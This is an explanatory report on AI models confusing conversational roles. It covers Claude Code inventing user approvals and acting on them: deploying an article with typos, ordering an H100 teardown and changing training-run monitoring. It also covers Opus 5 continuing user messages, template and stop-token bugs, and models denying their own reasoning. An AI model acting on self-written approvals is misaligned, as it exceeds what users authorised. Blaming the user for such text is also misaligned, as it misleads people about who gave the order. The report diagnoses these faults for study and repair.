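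| Fault | Where the message is in the string | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a request and later takes it for the user's | in an assistant message | the model's tracking of who is speaking |
| The model finishes its answer, then writes the user's reply | in an assistant message, after the answer | the model's ending of its turn |
| The harness stores the model's text as a user message | in a user message | the harness |
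| The harness adds its own text under the user tag | in a user message that the model never wrote | the harness |

In the last two rows, a model that insists the user wrote the message is describing its input correctly.

### Commands that Claude wrote for itself

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes two cases from late January 2026. In one, Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview an article and list its five worst errors. Claude listed five typos and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

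In the other case, Claude had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It then answered its own question, thanked itself, and said it would check the missing routes manually, as if it were Dwyer. Its first mistake was not stopping after the question. In the typo case, Claude also clearly mistook who had spoken, since it still attributed the command to Dwyer when asked about it afterwards.

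In April, Dwyer's *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026) added two cases from other people. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (the H100 is a type of AI chip) and then claimed the user had given the order. In the other, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as approval.

Dwyer first blamed the harness, which might have labelled the model's internal reasoning as user messages. Readers then reported similar errors in other interfaces and models, including on ChatGPT's website, and Dwyer added their doubts about this explanation to the article. Ye and colleagues blame the model, citing reports of this pattern in Claude as evidence that models confuse roles even when not under attack. Dwyer's screenshots fit both explanations, because they don't show which tag surrounded the disputed sentence.

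Young's LessWrong post *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* provides better evidence of a model error. Young and another user had left Claude Code running in a loop to monitor training runs. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:" and then acted on it, for instance by changing how it monitored the runs. They saw this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The label is ordinary text of the kind that introduces a speaker in a transcript. A harness that stores each message with a separate role is unlikely to add it, so the model probably wrote both the label and the message.

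None of these reports counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how common the error is. Dwyer saw it a few times in one day and then not again for months, and suspects that people notice it only when the model gives itself permission to do something bad. Some readers linked it to conversations that nearly fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in. A nearly full window may cause the error, but a long conversation also has more turns in which it could occur.

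### Software messages in the user's place

A reply to Young's post describes a case with Opus 4.6 from the end of March. Claude had asked whether to commit some changes (save them to the project's history). A notice then arrived that a background task had finished, and Claude wrote "Yes, please commit", followed by a detailed request to change a default setting. The user interrupted to say that they hadn't typed this. Claude agreed and disregarded the message, so it doesn't always insist that the user wrote such messages.

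The notice may have contributed to the error. The user's answer normally follows a question like Claude's, but here the next message came from the harness. Such messages are very common in Claude Code. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) analyzed 88 saved conversations and found that 86.7% of the 17,305 entries with the user role were not plausibly typed by a person. Many were tool results or instructions that Claude Code had inserted.

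The saved logs may not exactly match the tokens the model receives, since Anthropic's servers could mark tool results differently before passing them on. But if the two are similar, the user tag is a poor sign that a human is speaking, and the model has to infer who is speaking from the content.

Anthropic addressed the problem in version 2.1.205 of Claude Code. According to the release notes, notifications about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, to prevent "fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". The change is good evidence that models had acted on invented approvals, though the notes don't report how often this happened or why. The fix is a sentence in the notification, so it works only if the model takes into account what the text says about its source. Ye and colleagues' role probes suggest that models do respond to such statements.

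### Two faults at once in Cursor

In May 2026, a customer of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported on the company's forum a fault in Cursor's own software and a model error that happened at the same time (*Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, 2026). The agent, running on Opus 4.7, had offered a choice of options. A message in Chinese that the customer hadn't sent then appeared, choosing option B. It began with "Human:" and a date, and the choice was inside the tags that Cursor puts around a user's request. The agent treated the message as a real answer.

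Other messages described the model's previous response as interrupted and included an instruction to continue. Cursor's staff confirmed that the editor sometimes added this text after a complete response. The model then followed the instruction and started another turn, so the turn error came from the editor.

The staff attributed the invented choice to a second bug, in which the model repeats tags from its prompt. Cursor's tags were ordinary text, and the software didn't escape them (convert them into a form that can't pass for real tags), so a copied tag could look like the start of a real user message. Together, the two bugs produced a loop that used up part of the customer's paid quota.

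In a separate thread, *Cursor Agent automatically injects false "previous response was interrupted" continuation*, staff linked the first bug to a conversation that filled about 75% of the context window. Most earlier reports had involved a different operating system or Anthropic's Sonnet models, so the bug wasn't specific to Opus 4.7.

The staff later said that the false interruptions had become much less common in new versions of the editor, but that they were still tracking the invented user messages. If so, fixing the first fault didn't remove the second, which supports treating them as separate faults.

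Models can also write as the system. Bolt, a service that builds apps with AI, warned customers that Opus 4.7 occasionally produced "unexpected system-style messages", such as comments on whether harmless code was malicious. Sometimes the model then paused or failed to finish its task. Bolt called this a formatting issue in the model's output and recommended switching to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet until it had a fix. That advice suggests the problem came from the model, although Bolt deployed a fix itself.

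### Opus 5 and the unfinished message

In late July 2026, users found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes continued a user's message instead of answering it. They had sent ordinary messages through Anthropic's own interfaces, whereas researchers can deliberately make a model invent a user turn by opening one for it to complete.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text*, another LessWrong post, gives "see the below" followed by a dash as one prompt that worked. Claude often responded with what looked like the rest of the message, such as a personal question or a whole conversation between a user and an assistant. When users asked why it had written this, it consistently claimed that the text came from their prompt.

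A 2026 post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, measured the effect with 649 requests through Amazon's cloud service and 720 through Anthropic's programming interface. The main test message was just three dashes, which make a horizontal line in the formatting language Markdown. Claude sometimes asked what the user meant and sometimes wrote an essay, a story or a specification. Replies to ten identical requests ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens.

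The author considered two explanations. Part of Claude's hidden template might have leaked into the output, or Claude might be continuing the user's text. To distinguish them, the author sent the start of a document header that ended with the word "post". The responses began with "_id", "_title" or "_categories", which extended the user's last word into names such as "post_id". A leaked template would be the same whatever the user had typed, so the result favours the second explanation.

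The content of the message also mattered. All twelve times the author cut off an ordinary sentence mid-word, Claude pointed out that the message seemed incomplete. When the cut came inside a document header, Claude continued the document. Claude therefore recognized the end of the user's message only in the first case, although Anthropic's software presumably closed both messages with the same marker.

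The table shows how often Claude wrote a document in response to three dashes on Anthropic's interface. "Thinking" means the model could write out its reasoning before it answered.

| System prompt | Thinking | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | on | 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | off | 9 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | on | 1 of 12 |
| A description of Claude chatting with a user through a messaging interface | – | 0 of 24 |

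Neither thinking nor the short system prompt prevented the error alone, but together they nearly eliminated it. The longer prompt eliminated it entirely. Opus 5 evidently could not tell from the markers alone that three dashes were a complete message from someone waiting for an answer, but it could when given a plain description of the situation. Each row has only 12 or 24 requests, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. The rates are weak evidence about ordinary use because they come from a deliberately odd message, mostly sent without the system prompt that a finished product would have.

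Twice in these tests, Claude also made the opposite mistake and saw a turn boundary within its own output where there was none. In one response, it wrote a user's story about learning to make mooncakes for a grandmother. The story broke off at the words "Am I". Claude then opened a block of reasoning, noted that the user's message had been cut off, guessed the rest of the question and gave advice on the dough. Internal markers of this kind appeared in about 1% of the responses.

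Some users thought the invented messages were other customers' private prompts. Luke Nicholls generated several hundred such messages and, in *What Claude Saw Below* (2026), considers a leak very unlikely. Many contained names and projects from his own saved memories, which the chat software adds to the prompt, and even the supposed user messages contained phrases typical of Claude. This is evidence against a leak in his samples, but it doesn't rule one out in other people's.

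One person on LessWrong reproduced the error about 70% of the time, while another failed more than 30 times in the chat application before succeeding through the API. After 2 August, Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5, although it was still easier to trigger in Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have fixed the error, but Nicholls notes that the company had not commented publicly. Outsiders can't tell whether such a fix changed the model, the system prompt or the way the software handles short messages.

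### Faulty templates and stop tokens

Users of open models can see similar errors even when the model itself works correctly. The chat template and the list of tokens that stop generation are separate from the model's weights, and a mistake in either can cause these errors.

Suppose a model ends its answers with an end-of-turn token, as Llama 3 does, but the software is set to stop only at the end-of-text token. A user asks "What is 1+1?", and the model writes "2" followed by the end-of-turn token. The software doesn't stop there, so the model keeps generating. A likely continuation is a new user tag and another question, which the model may then answer too. If the interface hides special tokens, the user sees a single answer that keeps going and contains questions the user didn't ask.

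The raw output shows where the fault is. If the end-of-turn token comes right after "2", the model ended its turn correctly, and adding that token to the stop list fixes the problem without further training. If the token is missing, the cause is more likely to be the prompt format or the training, for example a loss mask that left the token out.

A less visible fault is the duplication of special tokens, which Hugging Face warns about in its guide to chat templates. A template already writes the special tokens a conversation needs, but some tokenizers add their own at the start or end of any text. If a developer applies the template first and tokenizes the result separately, the same token may appear twice, which can make the model perform worse. Developers can avoid this by turning off the tokenizer's additions or by doing both steps in one call.

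The company's software can also reopen a finished turn. If the last message in the list is from the assistant, the text-generation tool treats it as the start of a reply that the developer wrote for the model to complete. The tool removes the end-of-turn token, and the model continues the old message. This is useful for setting the first words of an answer, but a developer who wanted a new message gets an extension of the previous one.

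### Reasoning that a model says it doesn't have

Ye and colleagues describe another apparent role error, in which a model writes out its reasoning and then denies in its answer that the reasoning exists. They say that many models do this, but that DeepSeek V4 and some Claude models are exceptions and can quote their reasoning in full. They suggest that reinforcement learning is responsible, because it rewards the final answer but not acknowledgment of the reasoning. They report the denials as an observation and don't count or list the models that failed.

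A model's denial may also be true, because many templates, including Qwen3's, delete earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Young quotes, the API removes earlier reasoning for older models but keeps it by default from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onward. If a user asks in a later message about the reasoning, the answer therefore depends first on whether the text is still there.

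Software faults can also delete a model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change made on 26 March 2026 to save time when users returned to an old conversation. After an hour without activity, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while a tool was running, even the current turn's reasoning was lost. Until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, Claude could truthfully say in these conversations that it had no record of why it had made a change. The bug can't have caused Dwyer's January cases, which predate it.

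In an informal test, Young asked Opus 4.8 in Claude Code to solve a problem in its reasoning, then asked for the solution in the next message. The model claimed that it couldn't retrieve it. Young took this as a sign that Claude Code discards the reasoning, but acknowledged that the model might just have been agreeing with what it thought Young expected. The test can't show whether the reasoning was missing or the model failed to report it.

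Someone replying to Young described a better design. They asked an Opus model to make up a story in its reasoning while only counting to 100 in its visible answer, and then to describe the story in its next message. When they regenerated only the description, the model gave a similar story. They then regenerated both steps and got a new story, which a further description matched. The visible answer was the same each time, so the model seems to have drawn on its hidden reasoning. This was a single trial, recalled from memory.

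To measure this properly, a researcher would put a random word in the reasoning and confirm that it is still in the token string. The researcher would then ask some copies of the model whether they had written any reasoning, and ask others what the word was. If the model usually denied having written any reasoning but could still give the word, the text would be available to it and the denial would be false. If it denied the reasoning and couldn't give the word, it might be unable to report what the reasoning contains, even if the reasoning still affects its answers.
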